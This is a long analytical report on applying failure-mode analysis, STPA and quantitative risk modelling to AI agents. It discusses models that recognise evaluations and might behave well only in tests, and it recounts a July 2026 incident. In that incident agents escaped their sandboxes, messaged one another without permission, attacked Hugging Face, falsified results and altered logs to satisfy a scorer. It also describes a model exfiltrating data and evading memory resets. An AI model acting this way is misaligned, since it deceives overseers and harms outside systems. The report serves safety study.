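The common-cause calculation covers causes that disable several safeguards at once, like the fire at Browns Ferry, but agents can also pass failures to one another.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way around a restriction. If they can't communicate, one agent will succeed on average, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in ten million. If any agent that succeeds can tell all the others, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that all 1,000 will learn how.

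Limits on an agent's authority can also weaken as agents delegate work. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents exceeded their authority more often when tasks went through more layers of delegation, in some cases even while completing more of the tasks. In those cases, an operator who tracked only completed tasks would have seen an improvement. Pan and colleagues recommend checking every consequential action against the original permission, not against a summary passed on by another agent. An analyst can also give each channel between agents its own row in the table, including unintended ones.

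### Hidden failures

Adaptation weakens the detection rating most. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can be stuck open without causing trouble until someone urgently has to close it.

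Regular testing is the usual remedy for failures that go unnoticed. If a valve sticks once in ten years on average and staff test it every year, each failure goes unnoticed for about six months, so the valve is stuck about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%. These figures hold only if a stuck valve fails the test. If a faulty AI model can pass its test, testing it more often may not help.

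MIRI's engineer argues that training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Suppose developers put a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving them, and it deceives them. If they then train it until it passes the test, it might stop deceiving people, or it might learn to recognise the simulation and deceive people only elsewhere. Both changes produce a pass, so training rewards them equally and the developers can no longer use that test to tell them apart.

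The argument shows that concealment is possible, but not how common it is. Behaving well everywhere may be easier to learn than behaving well only in tests, particularly if the tests are varied. The risk of concealment is greatest when the tests resemble one another and differ from real work, and developers can reduce it by keeping some tests out of training.

A recent OpenAI test shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. The test, based on the July incident, measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of its public version, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra may well be safer, but OpenAI had also begun training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and a model that had only learned to recognise such situations would get the same score. OpenAI's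 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Models that recognise tests

To behave well only in tests, a model must be able to tell tests from real use, and leading models often can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect recognition gets 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

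These scores measure what a model can do when asked, which may be more than it does unprompted. They would be too low if a model concealed its ability. Many of the test records were short exam-style questions, and a realistic trial in a control room might be harder to recognise as a test.

Reading a model's output is a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six models that anyone can download. In every model, the activity in at least one layer distinguished test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a test of honesty contained no sign that the model had recognised the test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one. Artificially strengthening the signal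 made models mention tests more often, so it has some influence on what they write.

Anthropic's models show a similar gap. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of test awareness in about 29% of transcripts. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed this awareness only internally and 0.8% only in the text. Anthropic also found significant awareness in the later Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. The most reassuring evidence is Anthropic's report that, although Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

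Some evaluators already withhold results for this reason. Anthropic said it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model had often recognised them as tests, so the results might not represent its behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined, for similar reasons, to assess a leading model's alignment.

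*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of test awareness measured. A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily think about tests unprompted or change its behaviour.

### Ratings based on test results

The distortion depends on how a model uses its ability to recognise tests. In the worst case, the model misbehaves whenever it rates a task as likely enough to be real. The table covers this case, assuming that the model recognises tests as well as the best one in Li and colleagues' study, which scored 0.89, and that its ratings of tests and of real tasks follow bell curves of equal width.

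| When the model misbehaves | Share of tests | Share of real tasks | Chance that 300 trials show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task seems more likely real than not | 19% | 81% | Almost none |
| It is fairly sure the task is real | 1% | 28% | 5% |
| It is nearly certain the task is real | 0.1% | 9% | 74% |

The model in the last row would probably pass all 300 of the operator's trial tasks and then misbehave in one in 11 real tasks. Nobody has shown that any current model behaves this way, and Anthropic's finding of modest effects is evidence against it. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in tests than in real tasks, because its actions in tests have no real consequences.

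Recognising a test matters more for some rows of the operator's table than for others. If an agent writes faulty code because it doesn't understand the grid, recognising a test won't help it much, so the trials for row A are still fairly informative. An agent that can report honestly but doesn't always do so could behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes the trials for false reports in row B and exceeded authority in row D less trustworthy.

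The operator could give such a trial two detection ratings, one assuming that the agents behave the same whether or not they recognise a test, and one assuming that they behave perfectly whenever they recognise one. The table should show both ratings, for example 4 and 9. A pass should count for little if the supplier trained the model on the same test. The operator can also make trials harder to recognise by replaying real requests in a copy of the control room. Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores alongside safety results, which would help readers judge how much weight to give the lower rating.

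### The July 2026 break-in

While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software, the agents escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the required answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers.

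Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Separable parts | OpenAI believes that training some agents to work together led others to communicate without permission |
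| A specification that defines failure | Agents pursued a passing score; 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 (of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
| Stable failure rates | Unauthorised communication and complex cheating became more common during training |
| Independent failures | Agents shared discoveries and took on one another's goals |
| A system that doesn't respond to controls | Agents tried to mislead the scorer; about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified results, all of them small-scale |

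These agents knew they were in a test and behaved badly anyway, so recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. They attacked because they were trying to satisfy the scorer.

Other causes were more ordinary. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. Staff had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant the messages were, much as happened before the Challenger launch.

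OpenAI says that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the outside investigators had no mandate to assess the safeguards. They also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A monitor that works on agents that make little effort to hide from people may fail when agents try to avoid detection.

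METR's findings also have limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information. There was so much text that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

We can only reconstruct what an FMEA from June 2026 would have contained, and hindsight makes the missing rows look obvious. The team would probably have listed an agent escaping its isolated environment, because OpenAI had tested that environment beforehand. It would probably also have listed cheating, a familiar problem in training. A team that followed the single-failure rule might well have left out cooperation among hundreds of agents working on different tasks, and it might have rated an escape as less severe because it pictured one agent acting alone. Updating the table after the observations in May would have added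 a row for communication between agents. Pan and colleagues' table of AI failures includes a breakdown of containment during an evaluation, with reduced safeguards as one cause. But they published it in September and cite the incident, so it only shows that the failure fits in a table once people know about it.

The incidents of that summer also changed Anthropic's overall judgement of risk. Its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI as low instead of very low, because disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The new rating shows that the company is more worried, but it doesn't identify specific failures, such as a monitor that wasn't running.

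### Software, people and attackers

Engineers were analysing systems that break these assumptions long before AI agents existed. Ordinary software changes with every release, and two copies of a program contain the same bugs. Employees may work more carefully during an inspection, so a bank keeps counting the money all year even if a cashier behaves well during an audit. Attackers study each defence and look for a way around it, so security engineers limit what any one account can do and plan for a break-in.

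Even a system that recognizes tests has a precedent. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The case supports testing AI agents under realistic conditions, but it was easier to investigate in one respect, because Volkswagen's engineers had written the deception into the software and investigators could eventually find the code. A model could learn something similar without anyone intending it, and there would be no such code to find.

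Pan and colleagues combine two of these precedents. They would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, including permitted tools, prohibited actions and stopping conditions, and restrict its authority like an untrusted computer account's. This is good advice for the electricity operator, whose agents start with passwords that an outside attacker would have to steal. But the comparison with people is limited, because a manager can't create 1,000 copies of an employee in an afternoon, and employees seldom change as much in a month as a model can between versions. Security engineers also find it hard to say how often a determined attacker will succeed, so their experience helps more with listing failures and controls than with assigning occurrence ratings.

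The logs, permissions, tools and release procedures around a model are still ordinary engineered parts. Each has a function that the operator can test without understanding how the model works. A monitor, for example, can be switched off, send its alert to the wrong person or raise the alarm too late. Once a month, the operator could have a harmless program attempt a forbidden action and time how long someone takes to respond. If OpenAI had checked its monitors before each evaluation, it would have found that they weren't running. Keeping separate records also helped in July. The agents altered some activity logs they could reach, but Greenblatt reports no successful attempt to edit the original source of the transcripts.

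Ordinary parts can still fail against an unusually capable system. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents combined software flaws that nobody had known about. Such a barrier's rating depends on the skill of whoever is trying to get past it, so a new model can make the rating wrong even if the barrier hasn't changed. The electricity operator should therefore repeat simulated attacks on its permission checks whenever it adopts a more capable model. The hardware limit in row D would need to be retested less often, as long as no software can switch it off.

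## Methods adapted to AI and what they have produced

The electricity operator's analysis is a made-up example, but researchers have published several analyses of real or planned AI systems. Some adapted FMEA. Others used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe instructions and missing feedback, or built models that turn test scores into expected losses. Most of these publications explain and illustrate a method, and hardly anyone has compared the results with what later went wrong.

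### Failure tables for machine learning

Salay and colleagues applied FMEA to an AI classifier for automated driving in 2019. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues included FMEA in a procedure for auditing AI systems inside the companies that build them. They demonstrated the procedure on an imaginary company's smile detector, so the example doesn't show what an audit would find in a real product.

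A neural network has no separable parts to list, but the process of making one has separate steps. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) therefore carried out a process FMEA of machine learning. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles. They divided the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from use, and listed 37 potential failures with a remedy for nearly every one. If data collection takes too long, for example, engineers may train a model on data from the wrong season. If they derive the test data from the training data, the model will look more reliable than it is.

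Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning specialists already know most of the remedies, but say the specialists tend to apply them after performance has dropped. The table prompts engineers to act earlier. But some of its remedies don't fit the failures. The remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm is to tune its settings, which may still leave the team with the wrong algorithm. The remedy for late data is to check the data for errors. A team that used the table as a checklist could complete both steps without fixing either problem.

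The 2025 paper did not show that the method helps, and left that to future work. Its sequel, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), adds a step for defining the problem and the hazards of the whole system, and another for producing the correct answers or rewards from which a model learns. The second addition matters for AI agents because reward hacking starts with a badly chosen reward. The sequel also gives new rating criteria, because engineers had found the usual ones ambiguous for machine learning. It illustrates the additions with self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots and calls the method proven, but worked examples show only that engineers can fill in the table. To show that the table predicts failures, someone would have to keep one from before a product's release and compare it with the faults that users report.

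The AI-FMEA that Pan and colleagues published in September 2026 covers finished systems. It lists twelve failure modes at four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents and their governance. One incident can involve all four. In the cyber-security evaluations they discuss, an agent found a route out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary, affected real systems and exposed weak supervision of the tests. An analyst who stopped at the first level would close the route but leave the other problems in place.

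Each row lists causes, warning signs and controls. For example, one sign of a corrupted memory is that an agent keeps reusing out-of-date information. The table has no severity, occurrence or detection ratings, so it can't be used to rank the twelve failures. The paper's three case studies illustrate other reliability methods, so they don't test the table. The table also has no row for an agent that falsely reports running a test, although Pan and colleagues count dishonesty as a failure of conduct. The closest rows cover unsupported statements and unsound reasoning, so a team that relied on the table alone could overlook the operator's row B.

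Boston and colleagues used severity classes adapted from FMEA to sort warnings from their document-auditing agents. Fixed rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking, which reduced the number people had to read by a factor of 43. But the planted errors didn't show up in the monitors' results, so the shorter list didn't help locate them. The monitors did find the gap between the system's stages, but the researchers already knew about it.

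### Language models that draft failure tables

Researchers have also tried to automate the writing of failure tables. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) gave general-purpose language models diagrams of car systems and had them identify the components and signals, predict failures and their causes, and rate them. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, and 70% to 90% accurate on the ratings, compared with answers an expert had validated.

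Each row needs three ratings, so if each rating is correct 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be correct in only 51% of rows (0.8³). The answer key is also a matter of judgement. The two hospital teams that analysed the same antibiotics process had only 17 failures in common, so a model that agrees perfectly with one team could still disagree with another, or with the incident records.

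The models could not reliably devise new ways to detect a failure, and they did worse with poorly drawn diagrams. Both weaknesses matter for AI, because the operator needs new detection controls more than help filling in component names, and even a good diagram of its agents would show the language model as a single box. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) note in their review of such tools, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, that FMEA becomes speculative when a technology has no history of failures. A language model trained on older tables doesn't have that history either, but it can still produce rows that sound plausible.

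A safer use would be to have a model write a second list after the human team finishes its own, so that the operator can check the rows that appear on only one list. This model should preferably come from a different supplier than the agents' model, because two copies of one model may miss the same failures.

### How STPA works

STPA is based on the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because someone gives the wrong instruction or lacks the information to give the right one. The analysis has four stages.

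The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths or a long blackout, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system, such as overloaded power lines, that leads to a loss under bad conditions. The team then reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint, for example, that the lines must not be overloaded.

In the second stage, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. The operator's diagram would include agents that change control programs, programs that open switches, reviewers who approve changes, and managers who set the reviewers' deadlines.

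The team then takes each instruction, called a control action, and asks four questions about how it could be unsafe. The table shows this for an instruction to disconnect a district.

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the instruction? | After a storm, the district stays connected and overloaded lines fail across the region |
| What if someone gives it wrongly? | An agent cuts off a district when nothing is wrong |
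| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The district loses power before its hospital has started its generator |
| What if it lasts too long or not long enough? | The district reconnects before the lines have recovered |

The last stage is to look for loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. In the first row, the alarm software might have failed, so staff don't know that the lines are overloaded. Or they might know, but be blocked by the hardware that prevents anyone from disconnecting more than one district. The operator's team, using FMEA, noticed this second problem only after choosing the hardware as a remedy, whereas a team using STPA would find it at the first question.

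### STPA applied to an AI company

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed a hypothetical AI company in which a model that may not be trustworthy helps with research and can read secret code. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched an argument that such an arrangement could be safe. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then concentrated on the hazard that the model sends secret data out of the company. The analysis lists at least 24 control actions, so asking the four questions about each one produces at least 96 prompts before anyone looks for causes.

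Mylius traced four of the unsafe actions to possible causes. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted theft but delay shutting the model down, because the company is rushing to finish its research and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the company clears the model's memory between tasks, but the model leaves itself notes in files it is allowed to edit. A list of component failures could easily omit the delayed shutdown, which can happen without any component breaking.

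The earlier sketch had left such causes implicit. Mylius points out that the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The comparison therefore shows only that a long structured analysis found more than a sketch. A fairer test would give two teams the same system and number of hours.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face allows an informal check of Mylius's list of 18 hazards from the year before. The list includes an agent that creates unauthorised communication channels, and staff who respond too slowly to an attempted theft. Both resemble what happened at OpenAI. But Mylius's example of the first was a hidden connection to an outside service, whereas at OpenAI hundreds of agents messaged one another. OpenAI's leaders also seem to have been slow because they didn't understand the warning, rather than because they were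 protecting a deadline. A list this long is likely to include something that resembles any serious incident.

Mylius also cites a Google pilot study that did not involve AI. Two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to study the reliability of a Google service. They found defects, and if Google had known about them earlier, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is better evidence than a worked example because the incidents were real, although the cause of an incident is easier to recognise after it has happened.

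### STPA compared with FMEA

Mylius argues that FMEA is a poor fit for complex systems because it examines components, while many dangers come from how components interact. This is plausible, but a direct comparison gives it little support. Sulaman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, applied both methods to the same car collision-avoidance system and concluded that the results were similar.

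NASA's guide to software FMEA tells analysts to consider functions that happen at the wrong time or in the wrong order, which is nearly the same as one of STPA's questions. The methods differ more in whom they include. An FMEA of the operator's agents could easily leave out the managers who set the reviewers' deadlines, whereas an STPA diagram should show them. Showing the managers might have helped with Challenger, where the failure table had a correct entry for the booster joint but the managers who wanted to fly could waive it. In an STPA, the waiver would have been a control action, and analysts would have had to ask what happens if a manager grants it wrongly.

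STPA has no equivalent of the three ratings. Mylius records the hazards associated with each unsafe action, so a team can begin with the worst hazards, but the method doesn't show how likely any of them is.

### Turning benchmark scores into expected losses

Touzet and colleagues found that public estimates of AI risk mostly measure what models can do, which is only the start of a path to harm. The research organisation SaferAI, where most of them work, has tried to model the rest of the path. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

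For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

As in Carlsmith's estimate, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the step before it. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data.

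Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, an attack needs five steps to succeed, each with a 50% chance, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage (all invented figures). The expected loss is 100 × 20 × 0.5⁵ × $1 million, or $62.5 million a year. If AI raises the chance of each step to 60%, the loss rises to about $156 million. If it also lets each gang make 30 attempts, the loss rises to about $233 million. The loss almost quadruples, even though the chance of each step rises by only a fifth and the number of attempts by half.

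Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without useful AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. They then linked this estimate to two tests of hacking ability, Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine attackers whose AI could solve everything up to a certain task. For each number in the risk model, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

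This takes a lot of work. The model for ransomware attacks on small companies had ten numbers to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, discuss them with the others and revise them. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cyber-security experts. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values from the experts' ranges and calculating the yearly loss each time, to produce a range of possible losses instead of one number.

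### How wide the results are

Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts on ransomware attacks on small companies, because both groups estimated that risk. The simulated experts' probabilities for the steps of an attack were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates for other factors, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its factors, two estimates that are each 70% lower make the total about eleven times lower (1 ÷ 0.3²). The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

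The human experts also disagreed with each other. Their mean estimate of the total risk lay above the middle half of the distribution, so a few very high values were pulling it up, much as a few high answers raise the mean p(doom) in a survey. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts made a different mistake, sometimes expecting less danger from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though it could also solve all the easier ones.

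In the models, the best AI of October 2025 appeared to increase the risk from seven of the nine kinds of attack and reduce it for the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two possible reasons for the reductions. The simulated experts thought AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which alone can lower an average.

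To estimate the mean of a quantity, the researchers add the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divide by six. If the damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could range from almost nothing to $20 million, the mean, or expected loss, is about $4 million. Lowering the highest value to $8 million halves the expected loss to about $2 million, even though the most likely value is still $1 million.

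The largest increase from the AI of October 2025 was for phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them money or access. This is plausible because language models write convincing emails, but it rests on some of the weakest evidence, since neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people and no human expert estimated the numbers for this scenario.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, though they think the models can help people set priorities. The changes caused by narrower ranges are a reason for caution in setting priorities too. The models are most clearly useful for showing where experts disagree. The human experts differed much more about quantities, such as how many people would attack and how much damage they would do, than about whether each step would work. Better records of attacks and their costs would probably narrow the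 range more than another hacking benchmark would.

Few records link actual losses to AI, so nobody can yet test these models properly. Murray and colleagues suggest reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold increase in losses and none appears. But the models don't include new defences, so this check can't show whether losses stayed flat because AI wasn't helping attackers or because defenders had improved just as quickly.

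Murray and colleagues describe a different approach by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who began with more than 12,000 real cases of attackers using AI, identified the steps in an attack that take the most resources, and estimated how much AI reduces the resources needed. This approach rests on more evidence, but a reduction in the resources an attack takes isn't yet an estimate of harm.

### Risks with fewer records

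Biological attacks are much harder to model because they are rare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes extending SaferAI's method to them, but notes that there is no database of biological attacks like those for software flaws and data breaches. The experts would have to reason about attacks that have never happened, so the panel would need people who know how biological weapons work as well as people who can interpret AI test results. The absence of attacks in recent years does at least limit how high the estimate for attacks without AI can be.

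*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, has assessors place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands instead of giving precise probabilities. Assessors also write down their evidence and assumptions, and collect the results in a report card with overall estimates. According to Murray and colleagues, assessors using this framework estimate the likelihood of a harmful scenario by multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. SaferAI's method instead estimates a probability for each step in a sequence of events.

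The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but multiplying them quickly widens the range. If each of the three probabilities is between 1% and 10%, the result lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. The method also places each scenario in a ten-level risk matrix, so Cox's criticisms of matrices apply. The overall estimates on the report card will be too high or too low if the assessors misjudge how the risks overlap.

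*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps step-by-step paths to harm for six risks, including biological weapons and the gradual loss of human control. Chin complains that people usually describe the danger of extinction from AI in vague terms. The paper gives no probabilities, but it provides the scenarios that most p(doom) estimates lack, and readers can dispute each step.

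The descriptions still need checking. Chin classes the reach of weapons risks as "internalized", which Chin defines as harm mostly confined to those directly involved. A second assessor would probably have noticed that this is hard to reconcile with the release of a biological weapon, which could kill people anywhere.

### Company risk reports

Most leading AI companies publish frameworks in which they promise to take certain precautions if tests show that a model has passed a threshold of dangerous ability. Mylius found that these frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but don't describe any systematic way of identifying hazards.

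Anthropic has published reports that examine possible routes to catastrophe one by one. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered routes such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic argued that each route was unlikely and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with the overall rating but had reservations about some of the arguments and evidence.

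A report of this kind resembles a failure table without the numerical ratings. Its main advantage over a single probability is that METR could object to a particular argument and still accept the conclusion. But the agreement may be weaker than it looks, because two readers could endorse the same sentence when one takes "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and the other takes it to mean 1 in 100,000.

The wording also makes it hard to follow changes over time. When Anthropic later changed "very low" to "low", readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold, because the words form an ordinal scale, like the ratings in an FMEA.

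Verbal ratings can also hide how doubts add up. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in an overall safety claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. Suppose a company examines eight routes to catastrophe and is 99% sure that its argument against each one is sound. If the arguments are independent, the chance that all eight are sound is about 92% (0.99⁸). The remaining 8% chance that at least one is flawed is more doubt than most readers would infer from eight separate assurances, though a flawed argument doesn't mean that a catastrophe will follow. The calculation also leaves out any route that the company didn't think of.

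## Setting the result against a limit on tolerable risk

Suppose the electricity operator's board will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that the agents black out the whole region. This is a tolerable-risk limit, the highest probability of a given harm that an authority or company says it will accept. The board needs a probability to compare with the limit, and the rough calculation covering both attacks and other causes gave about 1.7% a year. That is 17 times the limit, so the board should not let the agents install anything yet.

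The ranked failure table isn't enough to decide whether the total risk is tolerable, because each failure can be within the limit when the total isn't. If the table listed 40 failures, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a regional blackout, each would be well within a limit of 0.1% a year, but together they would come to about 0.4%, four times the limit.

The board could also decide without a probability by adopting a hard rule, for example that no software may be able to disconnect more than one district. The hardware proposed for row D would satisfy this rule, and engineers could confirm that by testing it, without knowing how often agents misbehave. But the rule doesn't limit how often the agents may cut off a single district, so the board would still want a probability for that.

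### Limits in other industries

Aviation uses both kinds of limit. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the rule that each catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion flight hours to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators assumed about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems. They therefore wanted all catastrophic system failures together to happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or once in a billion hours.

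An AI assessor could divide a total risk limit among the rows of a failure table in the same way, but this works only if the count of rows is right. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each only just met its limit, the total risk would be ten times too high. Nobody knows how many ways a general-purpose AI system could cause a catastrophe.

Aviation has a hard rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure if engineers can't show that the failures are independent. By that definition, dozens of copies of one model exceeding their authority together would be a single failure. If the resulting blackout counted as a catastrophe, the operator's original design would break the rule whatever occurrence rating the team gave row D.

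The FAA's guidance also covers hidden failures that could contribute to a catastrophe. If designers can't eliminate one, they can limit how long it goes unnoticed, so that the failure rate multiplied by this time is at most 1 in 1,000. For example, if a valve sticks once in ten years, staff would have to test it about every four days. For some equipment, such as emergency lighting, the FAA has found no way to calculate a probability because evacuations vary too much, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Regulators could do the same for AI failures whose probability nobody can estimate.

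*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that in Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it is worth. The former refinery engineer at MIRI says that well-run American oil companies routinely accept a yearly chance of up to roughly 1 in 10,000 that a single source of risk will cause one death.

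NASA accepts much higher risks. Its limit for commercial flights to the International Space Station is a 1 in 270 chance of an astronaut's death or permanent disability, according to *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements* says this limit applies to a 210-day mission. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives a limit of about 1 in 30 for the whole mission for the Artemis programme's first Moon landings.

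| Activity | Highest tolerable probability | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems | 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each failure condition | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft |
| British nuclear plants | 1 in 10,000 a year | Death |
| American refineries | About 1 in 10,000 a year, for each source of risk | One death |
| Flights to the space station | 1 in 270 per mission | Death or permanent disability of an astronaut |
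| First Artemis landings | About 1 in 30 per mission | Loss of the crew |

A limit on risk is of little use if people can choose how to calculate the risk they compare with it. GAO found that different NASA offices calculated the risk to crews differently, so the risk NASA accepted depended on which office presented the result. NASA recorded in 2019 that Boeing's capsule met the 1 in 270 limit, but technical problems on its crewed test flight in 2024 delayed its certification. The flight shows that a design's calculated risk can meet a limit before engineers have found all the design's problems, though it doesn't disprove the calculated figure, since the astronauts survived.

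Converting AI estimates into the risk to one person allows a comparison with these limits. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade means at least a 1% chance a year for each person on Earth. That is about 100 times an average American's risk of dying in a car crash, which MIRI's engineer puts at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. The expert panel's median estimate was much lower, at a 0.3% chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. This gives an average person at least a 0.03% risk of dying in it over four and a half years, or about 1 in 15,000 a year, slightly less than the risk from cars.

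People who drive cars or fly to the Moon choose to take the risk, and society survives their accidents. Industries also demand more protection when an accident could kill many people at once. A limit for AI catastrophes should therefore be far stricter than the limit for a refinery worker, even if the risk to each person is the same.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit on the risk of ending the world comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory, told the physicist Arthur Compton that a bomb might set off runaway nuclear fusion in the air or the oceans. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the limit to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton and wrote that he would go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was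 below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Buck's figure as one in three million, nine times lower.

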